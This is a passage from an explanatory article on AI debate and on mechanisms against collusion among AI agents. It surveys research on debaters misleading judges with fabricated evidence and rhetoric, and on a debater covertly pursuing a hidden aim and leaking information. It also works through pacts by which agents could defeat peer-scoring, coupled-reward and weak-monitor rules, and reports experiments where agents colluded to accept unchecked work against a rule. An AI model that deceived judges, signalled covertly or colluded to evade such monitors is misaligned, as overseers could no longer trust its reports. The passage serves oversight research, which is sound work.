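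This result depends on a false message being as easy to send as a true one. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 answers have a serious flaw. If the critic can only assert that an answer is flawed, it will say so every time, and the judge learns nothing. Now suppose the critic has to point to a line that the judge can check, and can do this for 27 of the flawed answers and none of the good ones. A judge who always recognises a real flaw would be right 97 times, and a critic that went back to making the same unsupported claim about every answer would lose 27 debates it could have won. Irving and colleagues' design relies on such checkable messages, as in their prime-number example.

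Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative alternative, in which debaters supply missing evidence and concede each other's correct points. They prove that this does at least as well as competitive debate, but the proof compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. They acknowledge that competitive debate can also have informative equilibria, and that both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found settings where it helped. The proof therefore shows only that rivalry doesn't guarantee a gain.

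The collaborative design also assumes that each debater's reward is the amount of information its message gives the judge about the right answer. A trainer could calculate this reward for questions with known answers, but debate is needed for questions whose answers are unknown. The design also gives up the opposed rewards that discourage debaters from colluding.

In the experiments, the payoffs were only instructions in a prompt. Pairs of models looked for errors in GPT-4's answers, and the score, out of 100, penalised missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini averaged 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 77.3. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the pair scored 83.5 in collaborative debate and only 62.1 in competitive debate. With Llama as the judge, the scores were 83.1 and 71.0, so the size of the drop seems to have depended partly on which model judged.

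In the theoretical model, a judge who reasons correctly can ignore a useless debate, but these judges did worse than one AI model working alone. Chen and colleagues explain that real judges don't reason perfectly, and that the competitive debaters misled them with fabricated evidence and overconfident claims.

The instruction to collaborate may not explain the whole difference. Collaborative debaters also had to quote their evidence, which a program checked for an exact match, and they skipped the debate if their first answers agreed. Letting competitive debaters skip those cases too improved their results but didn't close the gap. Checked quotations make a message harder to fake, so they could help competitive debaters as well.

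### Judges who respond to style

A debater arguing for the truth can still lose to an opponent that presents its case better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers used four stories and 68 debates, including one plain debate per story. In the rest, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring the reader on early information, logical fallacies, technical jargon, or greater length. The researchers applied each technique to both the right side and the wrong side, which let them separate its effect from that of being right.

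The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

In the example with 100 answers, the judge was right about 85 times with an opposed debater and 70 times without one, and unfounded attacks persuaded it 10% of the time. If rhetoric caused a shift of this size, raising that 10% to 18.6%, the judge would be right about 79 times, and its third-party advantage would fall from 15 answers to 9. If rhetoric also made real flaws more convincing by the same amount, the judge would be right about 81 times. That is still fewer than 85, because the critic has many more good answers to attack than bad ones.

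However, the 8.6 points may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the study doesn't show whether training would produce them, though training that rewards winning would presumably favour any technique that works.

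People picked the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an order effect. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two rates come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

Some judges resisted manipulation better than others. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdict with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. The researchers suggest trying checklists that direct judges to the evidence and logic. Checklists may improve accuracy by less than this gap, since people who focus on evidence without a reminder may be better judges anyway.

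### One persuasive agent in a group

Many group debates have no separate judge, and the agents revise their own answers after reading the others'. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adversarial agent in such a group can lower accuracy by 10–40% and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. It does this with coherent, confident arguments, without any technical attack. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. Letting agents look up documents, or generate several arguments and choose the best, could make the adversary more convincing.

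This is weaker evidence against debate between rivals, because agents looking for a shared answer have no particular reason to expose one another. The problem also occurs without an adversary. When Chen and colleagues told pairs of agents to seek consensus, a strong agent often gave up its correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times to justify changing a verdict, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three models. Grok changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases.

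One possible defence is to use judges that reason at length before answering. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that such models held their initial beliefs more firmly. But they were also much more persuasive when they shared their reasoning, so reasoning at length could help a dishonest debater too. A judge that resists persuasion would also be harder for an honest debater to correct.

### When both debaters make the same mistake

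Two copies of one model have learned from the same text and tend to have the same blind spots, so they may agree on a wrong answer simply because both believe it. If they can see each other's answers, even a slight shared bias can grow into near-total agreement.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this growth with a model that physicists use for magnets. Suppose identical agents choose between two answers, which count as −1 and +1, and let m be the average. In a large group, the average in the next round is

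tanh(km + b),

where tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The number b represents the agents' own bias. The number k is their tendency to conform, multiplied by how many others each agent sees and divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Suppose b is 0.1. In the first round the agents answer independently, and about 55% choose the favoured answer. If k is 2, the share rises to 65% in the second round, 80% in the third, 93% in the fourth and 97% in the fifth. If k is 0.5, it levels off at about 60%. The critical value of k is 1. Above it, even a tiny bias can lead the whole group to the favoured answer, though in small groups the change around this value is more gradual.

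Okawa found a similar pattern when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose investments. At low temperatures they settled on portfolios heavy in US shares within a round or two, and higher temperatures weakened the bias. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents that compared answers from two models came to favour GPT-3.5's answers.

Mixing models helped only partly. As Okawa varied an artificial push towards one answer, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek. On the more realistic tasks, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models. Chen and colleagues give another reason to prefer different models. A judge that always sided with whichever of two models was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

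Debaters with assigned sides can't converge like this, but a debater may miss the flaw it is supposed to attack if it is a copy of its opponent. In the example with 100 answers, the critic could show the flaw in 27 of the 30 bad ones. If half of those flaws came from mistakes that a copy would also make, a copy could show only 13 or 14, and the judge would be right in about 74 cases instead of 85. In this example, the judge would lose most of its third-party advantage under self-play.

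### Telling a shared error from a pact

When neither debater mentions a flaw, the judge can't tell whether they overlooked it or agreed to hide it. An observer who knows about the flaw could find out more by questioning the critic outside the debate.

| | Shared error | One debater persuaded the other | Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic examines the answer alone, before the debate | Misses the flaw | Finds it | Finds it |
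| The critic examines it alone again afterwards | Misses the flaw | Now accepts the answer | Still finds it |
| The reward for exposing flaws in the debate rises | Still silent | Still silent | Speaks up if the reward is high enough |

Clear cases should produce these results. A higher reward might also make a critic look harder and find a flaw it had missed, so the last row means little without the others. A critic that recognised the test could also pretend to miss the flaw, especially if it shared an outside aim with its partner. A critic's silence in the private test is therefore weaker evidence than its finding the flaw alone and then leaving it out of the debate.

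Okawa's method can help with the first two columns because it uses changes in a group's average between rounds to estimate bias and conformity separately. For example, several GPT models showed a bias on a gender-stereotype task but no tendency to conform, which suggests that they would agree because they share a bias, not because they persuade one another. But Okawa didn't test for collusion, and two colluders who switched to a prearranged answer in the second round could look like conformists in this analysis.

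### Winning honestly while pursuing another aim

A debater can also use the debate for its own ends without misleading the judge about the question. Suppose it correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with sound evidence that also hints at poor maintenance. The judge keeps its full third-party advantage on the question it asked, but may also come to blame poor maintenance, a claim nobody has tested.

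Holland and colleagues, who give this example, call the strategy task-admissible latent optimisation. The debater has a hidden, or "latent", aim, and a strategy is "task-admissible" if it keeps the debater's expected success at the debate above a set level. Among the task-admissible strategies, the debater chooses the one with the highest expected value of Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its success at the debate, Ψ is its success at the hidden aim and λ is the weight it gives to that aim. It would have no choice if there were only one way to win, but most debates can be won with many different arguments.

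The researchers calculate the trade-off between winning and disclosing for the debater that reports a probability at each step of a long calculation. This debater discloses a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting every report up or down by Δ, depending on the answer. A larger shift discloses more but is easier for the opponent to challenge. If the debate requires precision d, the debater's chance of winning barely changes while Δ is below 1/(16d). Over T steps, the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until nothing is left to reveal, so doubling the shift conveys the same amount in a quarter of the steps.

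The leak is very slow in this model. Because d is at least 150, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until about 5.8 million steps. A debater would need a calculation with something like millions of steps to reveal a single yes-or-no fact reliably. The bridge example is more worrying because a choice between true arguments could convey much more in a few sentences, but the theorems don't measure how much.

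The proposed defence is a consistency check that lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as a single report. Honest errors tend to cancel out in this average, so the check can detect a constant shift as small as about 1/(d√W). With W = 10,000 and d = 150, this threshold is 1/15,000, and a debater that stayed just below it would need about 225 million steps for Δ²T to reach 1. Holland and colleagues prove that an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while a debater whose constant shift is at or above the threshold wins at most 1/150 of the time.

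The guarantee covers only this way of disclosing information. A debater could shift its reports up and down in a pattern that averages to zero, and someone who knew the pattern could read it. The check also needs numbers the verifier can estimate for itself, so it couldn't show that a debater had chosen its evidence about the bridge because of what that evidence implied about maintenance.

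## Reward rules meant to prevent collusion

Besides zero-sum scoring in debates, several other reward rules are meant to reward honesty more than collusion. A rule is collusion-proof if no coalition can gain by deviating from it together, given stated limits on what its members can promise and pay each other. The limits matter because a rule that prevents collusion among agents who can't pay each other may fail once they can.

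### Outbidding the bribe

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, published 1986) studies a principal who pays a supervisor to report on an agent. In its example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the worker and supervisor can't secretly exchange anything, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

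Hidden transfers ruin this arrangement. A worker who would lose pay over faulty parts can offer the supervisor some of that pay to report fewer faults, and a supervisor on a fixed wage loses nothing by accepting. In Tirole's example, the principal sees only that the parts arrived, and the worker and supervisor can divide whatever it pays them without loss. They can therefore undo any reward scheme, which makes the supervisor useless to the principal. If the principal can observe some measure of quality, it can recover part of the loss by tying the supervisor's pay to that measure.

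A reward for reporting faults can prevent bribery if part of any bribe is lost in passing it on. Suppose that concealing a fault is worth 10 to the worker, and that a fifth of any bribe is lost in disguising it. The worker will pay at most 10, so the supervisor will receive at most 8. If the principal pays the supervisor at least 8 for each reported fault, no bribe will be worth more to the supervisor than the reward. More generally, if concealment is worth S to the worker and a fraction λ of any bribe is lost, the reward has to be at least (1 − λ)S. Leniency for the first colluder to confess relies on a similar calculation.

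According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), Tirole assumed a given cost of collusion in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992). The 2004 paper offers a reason for this assumption. A risk-averse supervisor wants a steady income, but preventing collusion requires pay that varies with the supervisor's report. This trade-off acts like a cost on bribes that depends on what is at stake.

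The principal can also cut the penalty for faults. If concealment is then worth only 5 to the worker, a reward of 4 is enough to prevent collusion, but the worker has less reason to be careful. Tirole concludes that the possibility of collusion considerably restricts the incentive schemes that a hierarchy can use.

A worker might instead bribe the supervisor in advance not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to include such bribes and find conditions under which the principal can ignore them. The effort of inspecting makes the bribe more attractive to the supervisor. Suppose an inspection finds a fault a quarter of the time and takes effort worth 0.5. With a reward of 8, inspecting earns the supervisor 8/4 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average. The worker would pay up to 2.5 to avoid inspection, of which the supervisor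 would receive 2, so the supervisor takes the bribe. The principal would have to raise the reward to 10 to prevent this. The principal also needs evidence that a supervisor can hide but not forge, or the reward will encourage the supervisor to invent faults.

Hidden transfers need not involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and superiors struggled to get information from them. AI agents could reward each other with information or help, which the agents on the July 2026 message board gave one another freely.

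Tirole also argues that long relationships help coalitions enforce their bargains, which may explain why organisations hire outside consultants and use independent, mobile corps of civil servants. If familiarity reduced the loss on a bribe from 20% to 5%, the reward in the example would have to rise from 8 to 9.5.

### When colluders have secrets from each other

The supervisor in the example knows how much concealment is worth to the worker. If it didn't, the two might fail to agree on a bribe even when both could gain from one. Suppose concealment is worth either 10 or 4 to the worker, with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. The supervisor can make only one demand, and the reward for reporting is 1.

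If the supervisor demands 4, the worker always pays, and the supervisor receives 3.2. If the supervisor demands 10, the worker pays half the time and is otherwise reported, so the supervisor earns ½ × 8 + ½ × 1 = 4.5 on average. The supervisor therefore demands 10, and the principal receives a report whenever the worker has 4 at stake. If the supervisor knew the amount at stake, the principal would have to pay 3.2 for those reports instead of 1. Reports on workers with 10 at stake would still cost 8.

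Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort built a general theory around the difficulty of colluding when each agent has private information. In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997), colluders need a side contract that gives each of them a reason to be honest with the other. If the two agents' information is independent, the principal can do as well as if they could not collude, unless it has to offer both the same terms.

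Their *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) has a less encouraging result for agents whose information is correlated. Without collusion, the principal can check each agent's report against the other's and learn the truth without giving up anything in return. Agents who collude can coordinate their reports, and the best rule that withstands this leads to a less efficient outcome.

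*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with line workers, if the two sides have different information and their collusion harms the organisation. Tirole, by contrast, expected the threat of collusion to push organisations towards impersonal rules.

### Scoring each agent against the other's report

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) proposed peer scoring as a way to control AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. Peer scoring relies on correlated information.

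In their example with two agents, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents see the signal H. If it is 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees H and the other sees L. The human wants both agents' actions to match the state, and gets a payoff of 1 if they both do and 0 otherwise. Each agent prefers action 1 whatever the state.

An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H. Each agent sees H three-quarters of the time and both see it half the time, so an agent that sees H thinks there is a ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔ chance that the other saw H too.

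Each agent reports H or L, and the rule treats the report as a forecast of what the other will report. The score is 2p minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the other's actual report. A report of H forecasts 2/3 for H and 1/3 for L, whose squares add up to 5/9. It therefore scores 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other reports H, and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if the other reports L. The four possible scores are:

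| | The other reports H | The other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw H expects ⅔ × 7/9 + ⅓ × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that saw L gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Reporting truthfully yields 2/9 more in both cases, so honest reporting by both agents is an equilibrium.

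The human then orders action 1 if both agents report H and action 0 otherwise. The reward also subtracts whatever an agent gains from action 1 and imposes an unlimited penalty for any other action. The agents therefore obey, and the human always gets 1.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a large enough reward of this kind can implement any feasible plan if agents of different types have different beliefs about the others. They note that raising an AI agent's reward, unlike raising a wage, need not cost money. But the designer has to know what each type of agent believes.

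### A pact to always report H

The proof covers one agent deviating while the others stay honest. In the paper, a "joint deviation" is a single agent sending a false report and then changing its action. The paper doesn't test the rule against a pact between agents, so the figures below are a new calculation from its scores.

If both agents are honest, each sees H three-quarters of the time and averages

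¾ × 5/9 + ¼ × 1 = 2/3.

If the agents agree to report H whatever they see, each scores 7/9 every time. The human then always orders action 1, which is right only half the time, so the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

In a single round the pact breaks. An agent that expects the other to report H can report L and score 1 instead of 7/9. With repeated rounds, the pact can hold. In the terms used earlier for a price-fixing pact, C is 7/9, D is 1, and N is 2/3 if the agents go back to honesty after a defection. The condition is

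δ ≥ (1 − 7/9)/(1 − 2/3) = (2/9)/(1/3) = 2/3.

An agent that reported H and is then ordered to take action 0 knows that its partner reported L, so the agents don't need to monitor each other's reports. Raising the rewards doesn't help prevent collusion, because it multiplies C, D and N by the same number and leaves the threshold at 2/3. If two agents could make binding promises, they could keep the pact even in a single round by agreeing that whoever reports L pays the other 2/9.

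The rule can also fail without a pact. Suppose each agent ignores its signal and reports L at random one time in six. Reporting L then earns 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 1 = 2/3, and reporting H earns 5/6 × 7/9 + 1/6 × 1/9 = 2/3. Neither agent can gain by changing, so this is another equilibrium. It gives the agents the same average reward as honesty, but the human learns nothing from the reports. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, distinguishes rules for which some equilibrium gives the desired result (partial implementation) from those for which every equilibrium does (full implementation). Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work.

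Changing the scores can remove the gain from the pact. Suppose the rule deducts 4/9 from an agent's score whenever the *other* agent reports H. An agent can't control the other's report, so honesty is still better by 2/9. But two reports of H now earn 1/3 each, the same as honesty earns on average. The two scores add up to 2/3 if at least one agent reports H and to less if both report L, so no pact can beat honesty, even with side payments.

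The rule can't do better than this tie if the rewards depend only on what the agents say and do. Colluders can always choose the pair of reports with the highest total reward, while honesty earns an average over several pairs, which can't exceed that maximum. Any further benefit from colluding would make collusion the better choice, for example if the agents liked action 1 slightly more than the designer had allowed for. To make honesty strictly better for the two agents together, the human needs some evidence that the agents don't control.

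### Peer scoring of language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a form of peer scoring on language models. The designer doesn't have to know what the participants believe, because a separate model, the "expert", makes the forecasts. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability, so an answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what others say.

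The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) to give deceptive answers, and its accuracy fell. Training it to prefer answers with high peer scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The same training with direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

Weaker experts were often better at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Peer scoring still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas AI judges that directly rated answers did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve the problem itself has to rely on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer damages its forecasts more.

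With a strong expert, the method can tend to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. When participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter judge that rated the answers directly reached 0.24. The method worked much better in mathematics and physics than in the humanities. All these models are small by current standards.

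The theorems in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cover one participant deceiving alone, and Qiu and colleagues call collusion a challenging problem that needs further research. In an initial test, they used four copies of the Llama model and told one, two or three to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest participants, but deceivers scored higher once they made up at least half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were.

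These deceivers had similar instructions but no joint plan. Colluders could choose lies that fit together, which should make their answers more useful for predicting one another. The experiment may therefore underestimate what colluders could achieve.

The two-agent example shows how this could happen. Suppose an expert knows how honest agents report, and scores each agent only on how well its report predicts the other's. With natural logarithms, honest agents average 0.085. Under the earlier pact, in which both always report H, each scores ln(8/9), or −0.118, so they do worse than honest agents. But if one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, each scores ln(4/3), or 0.288, and neither gains by leaving the pact.

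Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best equilibrium for every agent if all participants and experts start from the same beliefs. The example is consistent with this result because an equilibrium also requires the expert to forecast as well as it can, given how the participants really behave. An expert that knew about the pact would expect each report before reading anything, and the scores would fall to zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the expert learning about a pact as quickly as the participants do.

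### Rewards that depend on the gap between two actions

Bergemann and colleagues also propose "coupled rewards", which compare what two agents do. Each agent chooses a number. The human wants both numbers to equal θ, which the agents know and the human doesn't. Agent 1 wants its number to be θ + b₁, agent 2 wants its number to be θ + b₂, and everyone's loss is the squared distance from what they want. The biases b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs. The human doesn't know the biases but knows how one determines the other, for example that b₂ is always −3 times b₁.

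Suppose the biases are 1 and −3. Without further rewards, the agents choose θ + 1 and θ − 3, and the human loses 1² + 3² = 10. Coupled rewards add a term to each agent's reward that depends only on D, agent 2's number minus agent 1's, and on a setting η. If η is 0.1, the added terms in this example are penalties of 2D² for agent 1 and 7D² for agent 2.

Agent 1's best choice is then two-thirds of the way from the number it wants to agent 2's number, and agent 2's best choice is seven-eighths of the way from the number it wants to agent 1's. Both conditions hold only when agent 1 chooses θ + 0.2 and agent 2 chooses θ − 0.2. The human's loss falls to 0.08.

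In equilibrium, the gap is always η(b₂ − b₁). Here it is −0.4, so b₂ − b₁ must be −4, and the only biases that fit are 1 and −3. The human doesn't have to work this out, because the payment formulas already use the relation between the biases to correct each agent's incentive. As η gets smaller, both numbers approach θ. Unlike the peer scores, coupled rewards have only one equilibrium.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that simply penalising disagreement might lead agents to choose the same wrong number. Their payments prevent this when each agent acts alone. Their paper doesn't cover pacts between agents, so the next calculation is again a new one based on their formulas.

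The payments depend only on the gap between the agents' numbers, so they stay the same if both agents move by the same amount. When η is very small, competing agents both choose numbers close to θ, and their payoffs are about −1 and −9. If both move to θ − 1, each is 2 away from what it wants, and their payoffs are −4 and −4. Agent 1 loses 3 and agent 2 gains 5, so a side payment of between 3 and 5 from agent 2 to agent 1 leaves both better off. The human's loss rises from almost nothing to 2, still much less than the 10 it would be without coupled rewards.

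For any pair of biases, the best pact moves both numbers to θ + (b₁ + b₂)/2, and the agents gain (b₁ + b₂)²/2 in total. They gain nothing if their biases are exactly opposite, such as 2 and −2. Repetition can't replace the side payment in this example, because agent 1 always has the smaller bias and would have to make the concession in every round.

Once agent 2 has paid, agent 1 has some reason to break the agreement. With both numbers at θ − 1, agent 1 could gain about 1.33 by changing its number while agent 2 keeps its own if η is 0.1, but only about 0.16 if η is 0.01. The small η that brings competing agents close to θ therefore also makes collusion easier to sustain.

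The rule also requires the human to know exactly how the two biases are related. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards cannot achieve the ideal result if the biases can vary independently, and they leave the best design for that case open.

### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Another of their designs resembles Tirole's hierarchy, with a weak AI monitor as the supervisor of a strong AI agent. The strong agent knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants to choose θ + b, where b is its bias. The monitor can see b but not θ, and it wants the strong agent to choose θ + w. The monitor reports a value for b, and the rule penalizes the strong agent by twice that value per unit of the number it chooses. A true report cancels the bias, so the strong agent chooses θ.

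Suppose b is 0.3, w is 0.1, and the monitor can report either 0.2 or 0.3. Reporting 0.2 would leave the strong agent with a remaining bias of 0.1, which is what the monitor wants. To deter this, the rule also offers the strong agent a bonus for choosing an extreme number, here 1.6. The strong agent gains from taking the bonus only after a false report. If the monitor reports 0.2, the strong agent chooses 1.6 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then 0.03, compared with 0.01 for a true report, so it reports truthfully. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

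The deterrent fails if the strong agent promises not to take the bonus. If it chooses 1 instead of 1.6, a report of 0.2 reduces the monitor's average loss to 0.0003. The strong agent gains about 0.11 a round compared with a true report, because it pays a lower charge. Breaking its promise could gain it at most 0.12 in any round, so the prospect of future rounds could lead it to keep its promise. Like the worker and supervisor in Tirole's example, the strong agent and the monitor both gain from the false report, but here neither has to pay a bribe.

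### What each rule assumes

| Rule | Side payments | Repetition | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting | Possible, but part of each bribe is lost | Long relationships may make bribes cheaper | What concealment is worth and how much of a bribe is lost |
| Bergemann and colleagues' peer scores | None | One round | What each type of agent believes about the others |
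| Qiu and colleagues' peer scores | None | One round | Which expert to use, and that it forecasts honestly |
| Coupled rewards | None | One round | How the agents' biases are related |
| Weak monitor | None | One round | A limit on the monitor's bias |

Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static and suggest that a designer might revise the rules based on agents' past behavior. Even simple records would expose the pact to always report H. Honest agents both report H in half of all rounds, so ten such rounds in a row would occur only about once in 1,000 attempts. But colluders who knew about the records could lie less often. If they turned only one in ten of their mixed reports into a pair of Hs, both would report H 55% of the time instead of 50%, and the human would need several hundred rounds to distinguish this from chance.

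## Limits on communication, audits, leniency and penalties

A principal can also change the agents' surroundings instead of the reward formula, by deciding who can talk to whom, who checks the agents' work, and what colluders lose if caught. Idowu and colleagues sort the human versions of these measures into sanctions, leniency, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance, and propose an equivalent of each for AI agents. They describe their analysis as mainly conceptual, and researchers have tried few of the proposals on language models.

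### Fines and leniency

Under a leniency policy, the first cartel member to report the cartel escapes the fine. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

The two sellers from the first example show what leniency adds to a fine. Each earns 0 a round without a pact and 10 with one. A seller that undercuts its partner earns 18 in that round, and the pact then ends. Without enforcement, the pact holds if the discount factor is at least 4/9.

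Now suppose a regulator has a 0.1 chance of detecting the pact in each round and fines each member 60, after which the sellers resume the pact. The expected fine is 6, so the pact is worth 4 a round to each seller. A seller that undercuts without reporting still risks the fine in that round, so it expects 18 − 6 = 12. The threshold rises to

(12 − 4)/(12 − 0) = 2/3.

If a seller that undercuts can also report the pact and escape the fine, it keeps the whole 18, and the threshold becomes

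(18 − 4)/(18 − 0) = 7/9.

The fine makes the pact less valuable to sellers. Leniency makes betraying it more attractive by letting the betrayer escape the fine, so it has no effect unless sellers expect a fine. In this example, neither measure stops very patient sellers. To stop them, the expected fine has to reach 10, which requires raising either the fine to 100 or the detection chance to one in six.

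With leniency, sellers must also threaten longer price wars. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows that a pact can deter undercutting only if the immediate gain is no larger than the discounted loss of later profit. Without enforcement, one round of price war is enough if the discount factor is at least 0.8. With leniency, a seller that undercuts and reports gains 14, and each round of price war costs it only the 4 it would have earned in the pact, so even the most patient sellers need a price war of at least four rounds.

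The sellers may also come to distrust each other. A seller whose partner undercuts and reports it makes no sales and pays 60 for certain. If it thinks there is a 1-in-16 chance of this in every round, its expected gain from the pact is zero, because 15/16 × 4 equals 1/16 × 60. Leniency is therefore a form of divide-and-rule in which the regulator is the third agent and the public benefits.

A regulator could also pay a bounty for reports, but Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect it. In this example, if two sellers kept the high price for a round and one then reported, together they would receive 20 plus the bounty and pay 60, so they would profit from any bounty above 40. A bounty of exactly 40 raises the threshold for a lasting pact to 54/58, or about 0.93, so agents that are almost certain they will meet again could still collude.

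They also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that protects a defector from retaliation. A platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others cut theirs in response. If the guarantee were worth 10 a round, a defector would earn 18 once and at least its pact profit in every later round, so it would defect whatever its discount factor. Rivals that understood this would have no reason to punish the defector, so the platform would never have to pay.

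### Reports, deposits and collateral

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a reporting scheme for robots, vehicles and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the system can use these deposits to reward agents that report collusion. A reporter also puts down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Encryption hides who reported, even from the system's manager. Liu and colleagues report that the scheme performed about as well as a system without collusion in simulated and physical tests.

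The second deposit must be large enough to make false accusations unprofitable. With a reward of 40 and a 10% chance that a false report succeeds, a liar expects to gain 4, so the deposit must be at least 4/0.9, or about 4.4. This works only if someone can verify reports fairly reliably, which is harder when the evidence is a pattern of prices than when it is an email.

Colluders can counter leniency by requiring each member to post collateral, which it loses if it reports. In the two-seller example, collateral of 6 cancels the benefit of leniency and returns the threshold to 2/3. Increasing the collateral further has no effect, because a seller can still undercut without reporting and keep its collateral. If a seller also lost its collateral by undercutting, 14 would be enough to sustain the pact even in a single round. Anonymous reporting makes collateral less effective because the other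 members have to know whose collateral to keep. But in a pact of two, a seller that didn't report knows who did, so anonymity protects only members of larger groups.

The scheme also assumes that agents are rational and self-interested, which doesn't fit all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What a fine means for a program

A fine deters a firm because the firm wants to keep its money. A fine affects a software agent only if it lowers the reward the agent pursues, or if the agent's principal pays the fine and changes the agent as a result. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalizing agents through the reward signal, removing their tools or communication channels, and excluding them from the market. Simple learning programs respond to penalties in the reward signal. In an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024), cited by Idowu and colleagues, collusion between pricing programs fell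 towards zero as the penalty rose.

Most sanctions depend on recognising the same agent later, but a developer can alter a sanctioned model slightly and present it as a new one. If sellers escaped half of their fines this way, the expected fine in the example would fall from 6 to 3, and the threshold with leniency would drop from 7/9 to 11/18, or about 0.61. Fining the principal, or taking the fine from a deposit it has already paid, would avoid this.

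Copies cause a different problem, because leniency relies on one member reporting before the other. Two copies that always make the same choice would both undercut and both report. If only one of them, chosen at random, received immunity, each would pay an average fine of 30 and earn almost nothing from sales, so they would do better to keep the pact.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether restarting an agent is enough to stop collusion, using pairs of agents that had already begun to collude. The agents checked each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed them to accept work only after seeing its complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and the channel limited messages to 200 characters, so every acceptance broke the rule. Agents earned 10 points for a correct verdict, so accepting usually earned them more points.

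Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed from there under different conditions. He did this with 15 pairs from each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes that were collusive.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
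| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Agents told that rewards had stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Rewards stopped, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
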